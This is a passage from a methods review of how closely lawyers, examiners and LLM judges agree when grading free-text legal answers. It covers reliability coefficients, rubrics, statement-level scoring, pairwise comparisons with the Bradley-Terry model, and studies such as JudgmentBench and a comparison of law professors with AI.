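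In a 1968 study with 17 law professors as raters, single-rater reliability was 0.58. The formula gives a panel reliability of 17 × 0.58 / (1 + 16 × 0.58) = 9.86 / 10.28 = 0.96. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 people rated the accuracy of six items. Their single-rater ICC was only 0.31, but the panel's was 0.99, as the formula predicts.

A single person's score can therefore be quite unreliable even when a paper reports a reliability above 0.95. Readers need to know whether a reported figure describes one rater or the average of many, particularly if they plan to use only one. The formula also shows how many raters a study would need.

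| Single-rater reliability | Average of three raters | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.23 | 41 |
| 0.31 | 0.57 | 9 |
| 0.58 | 0.81 | 3 |

The first row uses the alpha for comprehensiveness in the human rights study, which is only roughly comparable to an ICC. It suggests that even the three students' average score was a poor measure of any one assessment. Raina and colleagues compared this average with scores from three LLM judges, found correlations of 0.16 to 0.33, and advised against replacing people with such judges. But a correlation with a noisy score can't normally exceed the square root of that score's reliability, which is about 0.48 here. The students' disagreement may therefore partly explain the weak correlations.

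The formula works with an ICC or a comparable alpha, but not with raw agreement or AC2, which don't measure the share of variance that comes from the answers. Averaging removes only errors that differ from rater to rater, so a mistake all the raters share remains in the average.

### What a study should report

Publishing the ratings themselves, with a code for each rater, is most useful because readers can then calculate any coefficient they prefer. Raina and colleagues and Piccioli and colleagues did this. If privacy rules prevent it and there are only two raters, a table of how often each pair of scores occurred is a good substitute. With more raters, researchers can publish how often each rater used each score and how many answers each pair of raters both rated.

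For each dimension, a paper should report exact agreement and at least one chance-corrected coefficient. If it also reports agreement within one point, it should include the level that random scoring with the same score frequencies would produce. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and exact agreement together because its labels are skewed. AC1 or AC2 can help, but a paper that reports either should also report kappa or alpha, even if the value is very low. When low scores are rare, the paper should report how often a second rater agreed with a low score, since low-scoring answers are usually the ones that could harm a client.

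Readers need more than a coefficient's name to reproduce it. For weighted kappa and AC2, they also need the weights, and for alpha, the type of difference. For the ICC, *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* summarizes a guideline that calls for reporting the statistical model, whether the value is for one rater or an average, whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement, and a confidence interval. Researchers often omit these details. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for cancer patients, counts ten ways to calculate an ICC and finds that none of the studies that used the ICC correctly reported which they used.

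Confidence intervals matter most for small samples such as the 28 tax issues, where one issue changes exact agreement by 3.6 percentage points. Researchers can calculate them by repeatedly drawing a new sample from the rated questions and recalculating the coefficient each time. They should draw each question with all its answers, because answers to the same question tend to be similarly easy or hard to judge.

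## How far legal raters agree, and what a task-specific rubric changes

Lawyers who grade the same free-text answer often give it quite different marks. They usually agree more closely when they check specific points instead of giving one overall grade. Some disagreement comes from gaps in the grading rules or unsettled questions of law rather than from error.

### Agreement on whole-answer grades

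Nagl reports four measurements of how closely legal graders agree when marking whole answers. Two come from Klein and Hart's 1968 study of law professors and Hufeld's 2024 German mock-exam experiment. The other two come from BenGER (2026) and LEXam (2025), which are collections of German exam cases and Swiss law exam questions for testing AI.

| Study | Raters and answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
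| Klein and Hart | 17 professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide | ICC of 0.58 for one professor, 0.96 for the average of all 17 |
| Hufeld | 15 or 16 correctors graded each of 15 scripts with a model solution but no point scheme | Highest and lowest grades 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18 |
| BenGER | Three blind reviewers graded 45 answers, 15 of them by AI models | ICC of 0.63 for one reviewer |
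| LEXam | Three experts graded answers by AI models | Quadratic weighted kappa of 0.49 |

When reliability is about 0.6, chance still has a large effect on grades. If grades follow a bell curve, two professors with a reliability of 0.58 would put two randomly chosen essays in the same order about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed. Averaging grades raises reliability, and a panel of three reviewers, each as reliable as those in BenGER, would have a combined reliability of 0.84.

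Hufeld's figure of 6.47 points is larger than the typical disagreement because it is the gap between the highest and lowest of 15 or 16 grades. If the grades for one script roughly follow a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about 1.85 points. Two correctors chosen at random would then differ by about 2 points on average, which is still a lot for a weak candidate, who needs 4 points to pass.

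These numbers aren't a sound basis for ranking the studies, because the measures differ. Hufeld's is a distance in points, which doesn't account for how much the scripts differed in quality, while the ICC and weighted kappa depend on those differences. The AI answers in LEXam may have been more alike than the essays the professors graded, so the lower figure doesn't show that the Swiss experts were worse graders.

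### When disagreement is an error and when it is a real dispute

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) examined where graders disagree as well as how much. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council independently graded the same 15 answers, five for each of three questions on company and partnership law. They had the official model answer to each question and the Bar Council's grading regulation, and scored each answer from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. They had not practiced together on other answers first.

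Krippendorff's alpha for all 15 answers was 0.36, with a wide 95% confidence interval (−0.09 to 0.71) because there were so few answers. Alpha was 0.75 for two of the three questions taken together, but −0.34 for the third, which is less agreement than random scoring would produce.

Most of that disagreement came from three answers. Each reached the right result but did not name section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, an exception for people who deal with a company in good faith. The official answer treats that section as decisive.

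| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First disputed answer | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Second disputed answer | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Third disputed answer | 2 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Mean of the other 12 answers | 5.50 | 6.25 | 6.08 |

The regulation gives a correct result 0 or 1 point if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 points if it is good. It has no rule for reasoning that leaves out a decisive section. Examiner A considered such reasoning nearly worthless. Examiners B and C gave credit for discussing the issue without citing the section number, as the first answer did with good faith.

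Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since A took the same view of all three answers. General strictness doesn't explain it either, because A scored the other 12 answers less than a point below B and C on average. Both readings fit the regulation, but Akarajaradwong and colleagues seem to have found the gap in it by looking at where the scores diverged. Excluding the most disputed answers would raise agreement in almost any study, so the 0.75 probably overstates agreement somewhat.

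The examiners also agreed on the legal result and differed only on how heavily to penalize a missing citation. The Bar Council could settle that by adding a sentence to its regulation, but it couldn't settle a question that divides the courts that way.

| Source of disagreement | How to recognize it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A slip, such as an overlooked sentence or a repealed statute | The rater changes the score after seeing the passage or the source | Correct the score |
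| A gap in the grading rule | Raters describe the answer in the same way but give it different credit | Add a rule and regrade every answer |
| Unsettled law | Each rater can cite respectable authority for a different result | Accept both results and score how well the answer argues |

To find out which one applies, researchers can ask each rater for a written reason, show the raters one another's reasons and let them revise their scores. They should also keep the original scores, because a junior rater may defer to a senior colleague without having made a mistake.

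### One label or several acceptable grades

Most studies need a final score for each answer. The usual method is adjudication, in which two raters score independently and a third person or a discussion resolves their differences. According to Nagl, the new US bar exam, NextGen, grades written answers this way. Adjudication corrects slips well and produces one number that is easy to analyze.

Adjudication works less well for a real dispute. In the Thai study, all three of A's low scores would count as errors under a majority vote. Averaging would give the first disputed answer 5.3 points, which falls in the range for "acceptable" reasoning, a category none of the examiners chose for it.

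The alternative is to keep a set of acceptable grades. For the first disputed answer, the set would contain scores from 0 to 1 and from 7 to 8. A score of 4 would be wrong because neither reading supports it. The set needs limits, since a rater who may choose any grade isn't applying a standard. A specialist should therefore write down each reading and the rule or authority that supports it.

A rater must also apply the same reading to every answer. Otherwise, they could excuse a missing citation in an answer from a system they like and penalize it in one from another system. Nagl describes a similar requirement in German examination law. Examiners may set their own standards for a task, and need not share them with other examiners, but must apply them equally to all scripts.

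A comparison of AI systems can reach different conclusions under the two readings. Suppose two systems each answer ten questions like the disputed Thai one and always reach the right result. System X always names the decisive section, while system Y names it half the time. An answer that names the section earns 7 points under either reading. An answer that omits it earns 1 point under the strict reading and 7 under the lenient one. X therefore averages 7.0 under both readings, while Y averages 4.0 under the strict reading and 7.0 under the lenient one. Because X leads by 3 points under the strict reading and ties with Y under the lenient one, a study should report both results.

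The choice also matters when researchers use human scores to select an LLM judge. Nagl cites research in which judges selected for agreement with forced single labels performed up to 31% worse.

### How a rubric or a list of statements works

A task-specific rubric replaces one overall judgment with several smaller ones. Here is a possible rubric for answers to the tenant whose landlord wants to charge for faded paint. The last column scores the answer that cites section 21 instead of section 12.

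| Criterion | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| States that landlords may not charge for ordinary wear | 2 | 2 |
| Cites section 12 for that rule | 2 | 0 |
| Applies the rule to paint that faded over six years | 2 | 2 |
| Mentions the tenancy tribunal | 1 | 0 |
| Gives the one-year time limit | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 4 |

To write a task-specific rubric, a specialist solves the problem and lists the steps that a good answer needs. The specialist then turns each step into a yes-or-no question for raters and decides how many points it is worth. Nagl recommends giving credit for arguments rather than results alone, so that a well-argued alternative can also earn points. If a defensible alternative skips some steps or adds others, the rubric needs a separate set of questions for it.

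The specialist should finish the rubric before grading begins. Raters then mark each criterion and note the passage that earned the credit, and a program adds up the points. If a criterion turns out to be faulty, the specialist corrects it and the raters regrade every answer it affects.

Raters who give a single correctness score have to decide how much citing the wrong section matters. With the rubric, they only have to check whether the answer cites section 12, because the specialist has already decided how many points to deduct for the error. Some of the disagreement therefore shifts to the specialists who write rubrics, since another specialist might have given the time limit one point instead of three. Agreement among raters who share a rubric doesn't measure this. Researchers would have to ask two specialists to write rubrics independently and compare the results.

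The method in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* starts from the answer instead of a list of expected steps. A language model splits the answer into single statements, which the paper calls legal data points. A lawyer marks each statement as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important points that are missing. The scores follow from the counts:

correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect)

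precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant)

recall = correct / (correct + missing)

The relevance score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if precision and recall are both high. In one example, the answer to a question about a contract's payment terms has two correct statements and one irrelevant one, and it omits the rule on suspending services when the customer pays late. Correctness is 2/2 = 1, while precision and recall are both 2/3, so relevance is 0.67.

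This method doesn't require a specialist to write criteria for each question. But it gives every statement the same weight, so an answer with nine correct statements and one wrong deadline scores 0.9 for correctness.

### How much agreement improves

The most direct evidence on human legal graders comes from a German mock exam in public law. Nagl reports that Strecker and colleagues compared two groups of graders and found an average spread of 5.25 points without a grading scheme and 2.94 points, or 44% less, with one. Because a range grows with the number of graders, these figures are comparable only if the groups were about the same size. Even with the scheme, a spread of almost 3 points out of 18 is substantial disagreement. In another study that Nagl cites, shared criteria did not make the marking of law papers consistent when the markers had not discussed how to apply them.

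*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) reports much closer agreement. Its test collection, LEGIT, contains Korean civil and administrative cases. A language model turned each court judgment into a tree of issues, and the researchers corrected the trees for the 300 test cases by hand. In a dispute over accident insurance, for example, the main issue is whether the insurer must pay, and the issues below it are whether the death was sudden, fortuitous and external.

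An AI system receives the facts and predicts the court's order. It earns 5 points for the right order, up to 2 for covering the issues in the tree and up to 3 for reaching the court's conclusion on them. Seven licensed lawyers in two separate groups checked answers to 44 problems containing 300 issues. For each issue, they marked whether the answer covered it and whether its conclusion matched the court's. The two groups' agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.87.

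The lawyers spent 12.78 hours on the work, or about 77 seconds per issue for each group. This cost about $2,400, at roughly $187 an hour. That is fairly cheap for expert ratings, mainly because the lawyers compared the answers with conclusions a court had already reached.

Several features of LEGIT make high agreement easier to reach. LEGIT excludes cases in which the judge has discretion, such as those on compensation for pain and suffering, so the lawyers saw fewer open questions than a client's lawyer would. The alpha also appears to be calculated from total scores, in which errors on single issues partly cancel out. Half the total depends on whether the predicted court order matches the real one, which is relatively easy to check.

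Lee and colleagues also compared their rubric with a single 0-to-10 score, and the rubric produced higher agreement. But that comparison used only language models as raters, so it doesn't show how closely the lawyers would have agreed on a single score.

Yes-or-no criteria don't guarantee close agreement between raters. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) has 413 questions on US law, each with its own criteria written by attorneys. Nagl reports a kappa of only 0.64 between attorneys who checked whether answers met the criteria. To apply a criterion such as "explains the exception", a rater still has to judge what counts as an explanation.

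The LeMAJ experiment compared whole-answer scores with statement-by-statement marks on 150 answers about contracts. With statement-by-statement marks, agreement between two legal experts rose from 0.77 to 0.88 on correctness, but only from 0.53 to 0.54 on relevance. Judging by the results for each contract type, these figures appear to be the share of answers on which the experts' scores matched. If so, they agreed on the correctness of 115 answers when scoring whole answers and 132 when marking each statement.

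Agreement on correctness did improve, but the improvement is hard to interpret. The researchers note that more than 90% of answers of this type are usually fully correct. Two raters who each called 90% of the answers fully correct would match on at least 81% of them by chance. The new method also changed what the score meant. Raters using the five-point scale could lower the correctness score slightly for a vague sentence or an omission, but the formula gives exactly 1 to every answer without an incorrect statement, so there are fewer ways to disagree.

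### Evidence from medicine on coarse and fine scoring

In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in more detail, but for medical answers. For each of 100 questions from real patients, they collected one answer from physicians and two from language models. Three physicians rated each answer as a whole and rated up to six of its sentences individually. The study measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which assumes that random raters would use every category equally often.

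| Quality | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentences combined into one yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Rating single sentences improved agreement on correctness but made agreement on relevance much worse. A physician can often check a factual sentence on its own, while its relevance depends on the rest of the answer. The same probably applies to law. A rater can check a claim that section 12 bars a charge by reading that sentence and the statute, but can't judge whether a warning about court fees is useful without knowing what else the tenant has learned.

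The value of 0.90 may be high partly because nearly all the sentences were correct. If each rater labelled sentences at random, calling 95% of them correct, Randolph's kappa with three categories would still be about 0.86.

The choice of method also changed the ranking. When the raters judged whole answers, the physicians' answers had a mean correctness of 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama 3.1. When they judged individual sentences, the physicians' answers scored 0.99, GPT-4's 0.98 and Llama's 0.93. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers marked the physicians down for being brief. A legal study comparing AI with lawyers could have the same problem.

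Raters took 460 seconds per answer to rate six sentences, nearly twice the 239 seconds they took to rate a whole answer. Rating three randomly chosen sentences gave similar results with about half the work. Sampling is risky for legal advice, because it may leave out a sentence that gives a wrong deadline.

### Objections to rubrics and coarse labels

Agreement can rise just because the labels are coarser. Suppose one rater scores three answers 3, 4 and 5, and another scores the same answers 5, 3 and 4, so they agree on none of them. If the researchers count every score of 3 or more as "acceptable", the raters agree on all three, but the study has lost the information about which answer is best. Nagl raises this objection to coarse labels in legal rubrics. Bologna and colleagues merged a five-point scale into three points because they considered the finer distinctions unhelpful. They may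 have been right, but higher agreement after the merge doesn't prove it.

Many coarse labels can add up to a fine-grained score. Ten yes-or-no criteria worth one point each produce 11 possible totals, compared with five on a scale from 1 to 5. Merging two scores also loses no information if raters can't tell them apart, which researchers can check with the original ratings. If a second rater gives higher scores to the answers the first rater scored 5 than to those the first rater scored 4, the difference between 4 and 5 contains information and the two scores should stay separate.

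Raters can also give a "no" to answers that differ in important ways. An answer may omit a time limit because its author forgot it, or because the answer defensibly concludes that the tenant has no claim. Nagl therefore recommends separate marks for "not met", "not applicable" and "uncertain".

A more serious objection is that a rubric contains only what its author foresaw. An answer might tell the tenant that the landlord broke this invented country's law by never registering the deposit, and that the tenant can claim compensation. This could be the most valuable advice, but it would earn no points under the ten-point rubric. LEGIT has the same limit because its issues come from the arguments in one judgment. A good argument earns no points if neither party made it and the court did not discuss it.

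Nagl suggests reserving a small share of the marks, such as a tenth, for sound points that the rubric does not list. Raters would have to justify these marks in writing. If they could award them on a general impression, much of the earlier disagreement between raters would return. When an unexpected point would also have improved other answers, it is fairer to add it to the rubric and regrade them all. Answers that take an entirely unexpected approach should go to a specialist.

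These replies don't settle whether a list can measure persuasiveness or good judgment. In JudgmentBench, for instance, attorneys' rubric scores barely recovered the order of answers written at three quality levels. Rubrics also take a lot of expert time to prepare. Nagl reports that each task in PLawBench, a collection of Chinese legal tasks, took about three hours of expert work. At that rate, the 50 questions in the SyLeR evaluation would take about 150 hours before anyone rated an answer.

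Yes-or-no criteria for law, authority and required content suit most studies, along with a separate overall judgment of relevance and usefulness. The criteria show which errors an answer contains, and the overall judgment lets raters reward strengths the rubric omits.

### Checking an LLM judge against people

Rubrics can also bring LLM judges closer to human graders. Nagl describes tests on 205 student scripts from four American law exams. GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' grades at 0.66 to 0.80 with a plain prompt, and at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professors' rubrics. On German exams, a grading scheme and sample solution also raised GPT-5's agreement with human graders but lowered GPT-5.1's, so researchers need to repeat the check for each model.

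Comparing LLM judges with human raters is fair only if both are measured against the same standard. On 341 criteria from *Legal Research Bench*, LLM judges had a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73 with the majority verdict of three attorneys, while individual attorneys had a kappa of 0.64 with one another. A majority verdict is easier to agree with than one person's verdict because it removes many individual errors, so the higher kappa doesn't by itself show that the judges did better than the attorneys.

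As a rough calculation, suppose the right mark is "yes" for half the criteria, and each attorney independently gets 10% of them wrong. Two attorneys would then have a kappa of 0.64, as in the study. The majority of three would be wrong on only 2.8% of the criteria, so a fourth attorney with the same error rate would have a kappa of 0.76 with the majority. By that standard, the LLM judges did slightly worse than another attorney would.

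The *alternative annotator test* avoids this problem by leaving out one expert at a time and checking whether the LLM judge or that expert agrees more closely with the remaining experts. According to Nagl, the LLM judge in LEXam passed this test.

A fair test of average agreement can still miss a minority view. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 language models grade the same 15 answers that the Thai examiners graded. On the three disputed answers, 22 models had mean scores of 5 or more, closer to B and C than to A. Some of the 22 gave middling scores of 5.5 or 6, for "acceptable" reasoning. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near A's scores, and it did not do so consistently. None of the models reproduced A's reading, so a panel of LLM judges would not have shown that a qualified examiner might fail these answers.

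When experts agree only weakly, an LLM judge can match their agreement and still make much worse mistakes. In BenGER, an LLM judge had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of the three reviewers. A fourth reviewer as reliable as the others would reach about 0.73, so by this measure the judge did roughly as well as one more person. But the correlation would be the same if the judge gave every script three points too many, which would pass many failing candidates. Correlation also doesn't separate small disagreements over borderline scripts from failures to detect that a decision is worthless. In the Polish appeals-board exam, the LLM judge's marks for the three failed judgments were at least 48 points above the official committee's, far more than ordinary disagreement among examiners could plausibly explain. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* argues that law requires answers to be "always correct",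 not just "correct on average". The models in that exam are from 2025 or earlier, and a newer judge might detect the errors, but researchers can find out only by including seriously flawed answers in the test and counting how many the judge passes.

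## Choosing between two answers instead of scoring each

In a pairwise comparison, a rater only has to pick the better of two answers, instead of judging each on its own as scoring requires even with a rubric. A severe rater and a lenient one can make the same choice, so severity matters much less. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people are more reliable at telling two things apart than at giving a value to one.

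Researchers often forbid ties, so raters must always choose one answer. If two answers are equally good, the choices should split about evenly over many raters. But an even split can also mean that half the raters firmly preferred one answer and half firmly preferred the other.

### How wins become a ranking

The simplest summary is the win rate, the share of its comparisons that a system wins. It depends on the opponents, since beating a weak system is easier than beating a strong one. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by giving each system a strength on a common scale. If systems A and B have strengths *a* and *b*, then

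probability that A beats B = *e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ)

The odds that A wins are therefore *e* to the power of *a* − *b*, so the gap in strength, *a* − *b*, is the natural logarithm of the odds. If A wins 75% of the time, it wins three comparisons for each one it loses, so the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10.

| Win rate | Odds | Gap in strength |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
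| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |

The gaps between systems' strengths add up. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A is 2.20 ahead of C and should beat it 90% of the time, even if no rater compared A with C. Only the gaps affect these predictions, so researchers usually set the strengths to sum to zero. A program then searches for the strengths at which each system's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

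Suppose C beats D in 80% of comparisons. A has faced only C and won 50%, while B has faced only D and won 70%. The model puts A ahead even though B has the higher win rate. A is as strong as C, so its odds against D are 4 to 1, while B's are 7 to 3. This gives A a 63% chance of beating B.

The model predicts every matchup from one number per system. This fails if A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, which can happen when different qualities decide different comparisons. If the usual winner of each pair wins two thirds of the time, the model gives all three systems the same number and predicts 50% for every pair. It also can't give a finite number to a system that has won every comparison, which can easily happen in a small study.

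### Comparisons and rubric scores from the same lawyers

Yang and colleagues tested whether lawyers recognize better work more reliably by comparing answers or by scoring them with a rubric. They took 30 tasks, 16 on business transactions and 14 on litigation, from a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. One task was to revise an indemnification clause in a client's favor, and another was to list questions for a first interview with a defendant.

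Yang and colleagues needed answers of known quality, but using either method to define quality would have made the test circular. They therefore had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels, which they called excellent, good and intermediate. The prompts differed only in the level requested for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions per level for each task. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience had judged this kind of variation realistic.

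The raters were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US firms, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with Harvey's rubric or compared them in all three possible pairs. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

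| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate of the higher level | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

For the rubrics, a "win" means a lawyer gave the higher-level answer more points, and a tie counts as half a win. Guessing would produce a win rate of 0.5 and an average rank correlation of 0. The advantage of comparisons over rubrics was statistically clear on both measures, with 95% confidence intervals for the difference of 0.067 to 0.186 in win rate and 0.494 to 1.021 in rank correlation.

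There are reasons to be cautious about the time saving. Each answer appeared in two of a lawyer's three comparisons, so the lawyer had already read some of the text before the later comparisons. Half the pairs also differed in length by about 600 words or more, which usually take over two minutes to read, so many lawyers probably skimmed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the speed may partly come from shortcuts such as favoring the longer answer.

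### Why one gap looks so much larger than the other

The methods differ by 0.127 in win rate but by 0.758 in rank correlation, although both measures use the same judgments. The win rate counts each judgment separately. The rank correlation is calculated by pooling the judgments of about 17 lawyers on a task, then comparing the resulting order of the three levels with the correct order.

Pooling lawyers' judgments turns a modest individual tendency into a fairly dependable result. If each of 17 lawyers independently has a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level, the majority will choose it about 93% of the time, compared with 64% if each has a 54.2% chance. This calculation is only a rough guide for the rubrics, because Yang and colleagues averaged the scores instead of counting votes. In their data, pooled comparisons put a given pair of levels in the right order on 83% to 97% of tasks,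 and pooled rubric scores did so on 53% to 60%.

Ranking only three levels adds to the effect, because the correlation moves in large steps. Without ties, it can take only four values.

| Order from best to worst | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Excellent, good, intermediate | 1 |
| Good, excellent, intermediate | 0.5 |
| Excellent, intermediate, good | 0.5 |
| Good, intermediate, excellent | −0.5 |
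| Intermediate, excellent, good | −0.5 |
| Intermediate, good, excellent | −1 |

A mean of 0.908 is about what a study would get if 24 or 25 of the 30 tasks had the perfect order and the rest each had two neighboring levels swapped. Single comparisons went against the intended order about one time in three, so the mean doesn't show that lawyers were right 91% of the time.

The results for less experienced lawyers also show how much the correlation depends on the number of raters. The three lawyers with up to three years of experience chose the higher level in 74.6% of comparisons, more often than the whole group, but the rank correlation from their comparisons was only 0.571.

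Adding raters would not necessarily improve the rankings based on rubric scores. With more raters, the average scores converge on whatever the rubric measures, and if that doesn't rise with the intended quality, the ranking stays wrong. The win rate is the better guide for someone who will ask one lawyer to choose once, while the rank correlation suits a test with many raters.

### Why the rubric scores did so badly

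The individual criteria seldom separated better answers from worse ones. When Yang and colleagues compared an excellent answer with an intermediate one on the same criterion, the two earned equal points 75.4% of the time. The excellent answer earned more in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%. Scores were not generally bunched at the top of the scale, and the lawyers' rubric scores covered the full range of available points.

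The rubrics also deducted points for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material. Removing these penalties hardly changed the lawyers' results but greatly changed those of GPT-5.4, which served as an LLM judge. GPT-5.4 gave intermediate, good and excellent answers an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 positive points, then deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0. The totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3 no longer followed the intended order. Longer answers may have contained more to penalize.

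Yang and colleagues also examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 67 matched one of the six qualities in the prompts, mostly completeness. A rubric made up largely of required points will miss much of the difference between a decisive analysis and a hesitant one. Nagl adds that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers. The study is therefore strong evidence against using these rubrics to rank these answers, but weaker evidence against rubrics in general.

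The comparisons were also far from consistent. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task agreed only 55.3% of the time. If each lawyer had independently had a 66.9% chance of favoring the higher level, they would have agreed about as often, 55.7% of the time. The lawyers usually saw different versions of the answers, so this doesn't show how often they would agree about identical texts. Only three comparisons involved a pair of texts that more than one lawyer had judged.

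### How much of the preference was for length

The excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones, and the higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. Length could have influenced the lawyers, but they weren't simply choosing the longer text, or their win rate would have been close to 0.993 instead of 0.669.

To test this, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, after Claude had rewritten only the lower-level answer to make it longer. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the rewritten answer had about 3,000. The lawyers had chosen the excellent answer in 70.3% of the original pairs, but they chose it in only 43.7% of the new ones.

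To estimate the role of length, Yang and colleagues split the original advantage over 50% into a part that goes with length, *L*, and a remainder, *Q*. They assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it:

50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3

50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

Subtracting the equations gives *L* = 13.3 percentage points, which leaves 7.0 for *Q*. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the 20.3 points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 94%.

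This 66% does not necessarily reflect bias. A longer legal answer may cover exceptions and risks that a client needs to know about, and the new versions may have been better in substance than the originals. They may also have been padded, which would have given the lawyers less reason to prefer them. The calculation can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Accounting for length weakens the case for comparisons. Under this model, lawyers would have chosen the excellent answer 57.0% of the time if the lengths had been balanced, not far above the rubrics' overall win rate of 54.2%. But the two figures come from different sets of pairs, and length may have helped the rubric scores too, so the advantage of comparisons may not have shrunk by that much. Repeating the rubric scoring on the new versions would help show how much of the advantage remains.

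### Other limits and the role of experience

The researchers set the quality levels through prompts, so "excellent" is the level they requested, not an independent judgement of the answer. All six qualities also rose and fell together, whereas real answers are often mixed, for example thorough but unclear. Yang and colleagues tested mixed answers with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and comparisons still did better than rubrics (0.58 against 0.45). They did not repeat this test with lawyers. The tasks cover commercial work at large US firms and leave out areas such as family, immigration and criminal law.

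More experienced lawyers' ratings matched the intended order of the answers less often. In comparisons, the win rate was about 0.74 for lawyers with up to seven years of experience and 0.557 for those with 20 or more. With rubrics, the most senior group, which had only seven lawyers, was at 0.506, close to chance. These lawyers may have been worse at recognizing quality, or they may have preferred shorter answers and had a different idea of excellent work from the one in the prompts. The results don't support the idea that senior lawyers make better raters.

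### Law professors' answers against AI answers

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, used comparisons to evaluate AI against human experts. Sixteen professors who teach contract law from the same casebook, at 14 US law schools, supplied questions that students might ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. One was whether someone who has promised $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race can take back the promise when the swimmers are halfway through.

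Each professor answered ten questions written by others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, which could look things up in the casebook, answered all 40 questions. The professors then compared pairs of answers 2,918 times without knowing who had written them. Each pair included one or two AI answers.

The AI answers won 75.3% of the comparisons with professors' answers, a gap of about 1.1 on the Bradley-Terry scale. All 16 professors chose the AI answers more often than not, and even the professor who favored them least chose them in 56% of cases. Individual professors' own answers won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with AI answers. The best professor ranked between Gemini and NotebookLM on the Bradley-Terry scale.

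These results also cast doubt on the assumption that each system has a single strength. Gemini beat the professors 75.9% of the time and NotebookLM beat them 74.7% of the time. If the professors are treated as one opponent, these rates imply that Gemini should beat NotebookLM about 52% of the time, but it won about 60% of their direct comparisons. Chance may explain part of the difference, but the professors may also have noticed different things when both answers came from AI.

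### What the professors were asked

The professors had to choose which answer they would rather give to a student who asked the question in office hours or after a first-year class. They were asked to consider clarity, doctrinal accuracy and usefulness for teaching, but to make an overall judgment. The 75% therefore measures what professors would choose for teaching, and nobody separately checked how many answers got the law right.

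The professors could also flag an answer as so poor that it would hinder learning. The flag rate was 3.5% for answers written by AI and 12.1% for those written by professors. Salinas and colleagues took the share of judges who flagged each answer at least once, then averaged over each author's answers. Rates for individual professors' answers ranged from 1% to almost 40%, so a few professors account for much of the 12%. The flags usefully add an absolute judgment to a relative one, but they depend on the judge noticing the problem and cover harm to a student's learning rather than to a client.

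The conditions favored AI in one respect, because the researchers asked the professors to spend no more than three minutes on an answer and to avoid research. These limits are realistic for a conversation after class, but the result doesn't show how AI would compare with a professor who had an hour. The judges also co-wrote the paper and knew its purpose, although one might expect all of them to favor their own profession. The AI systems date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

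Salinas and colleagues conclude that the professors' choices reflect a shared professional standard, but part of their evidence is weak. They compare the professors' agreement on each pair of answers with a minimum calculated from the AI answer's share of the votes. By the formulas in the paper, agreement can never fall below this minimum. If four professors split two against two, for example, the minimum is 0 and the agreement is one third. A more useful benchmark is about 64%, the agreement expected if each professor independently chose Gemini 76% of the time. Actual agreement was about 65% on hypothetical cases and doctrine, 68% on specific cases and statutes, and 77% on policy. Only on policy questions did the professors agree much more than their general preference for Gemini would produce.

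### Whether the study controlled for length

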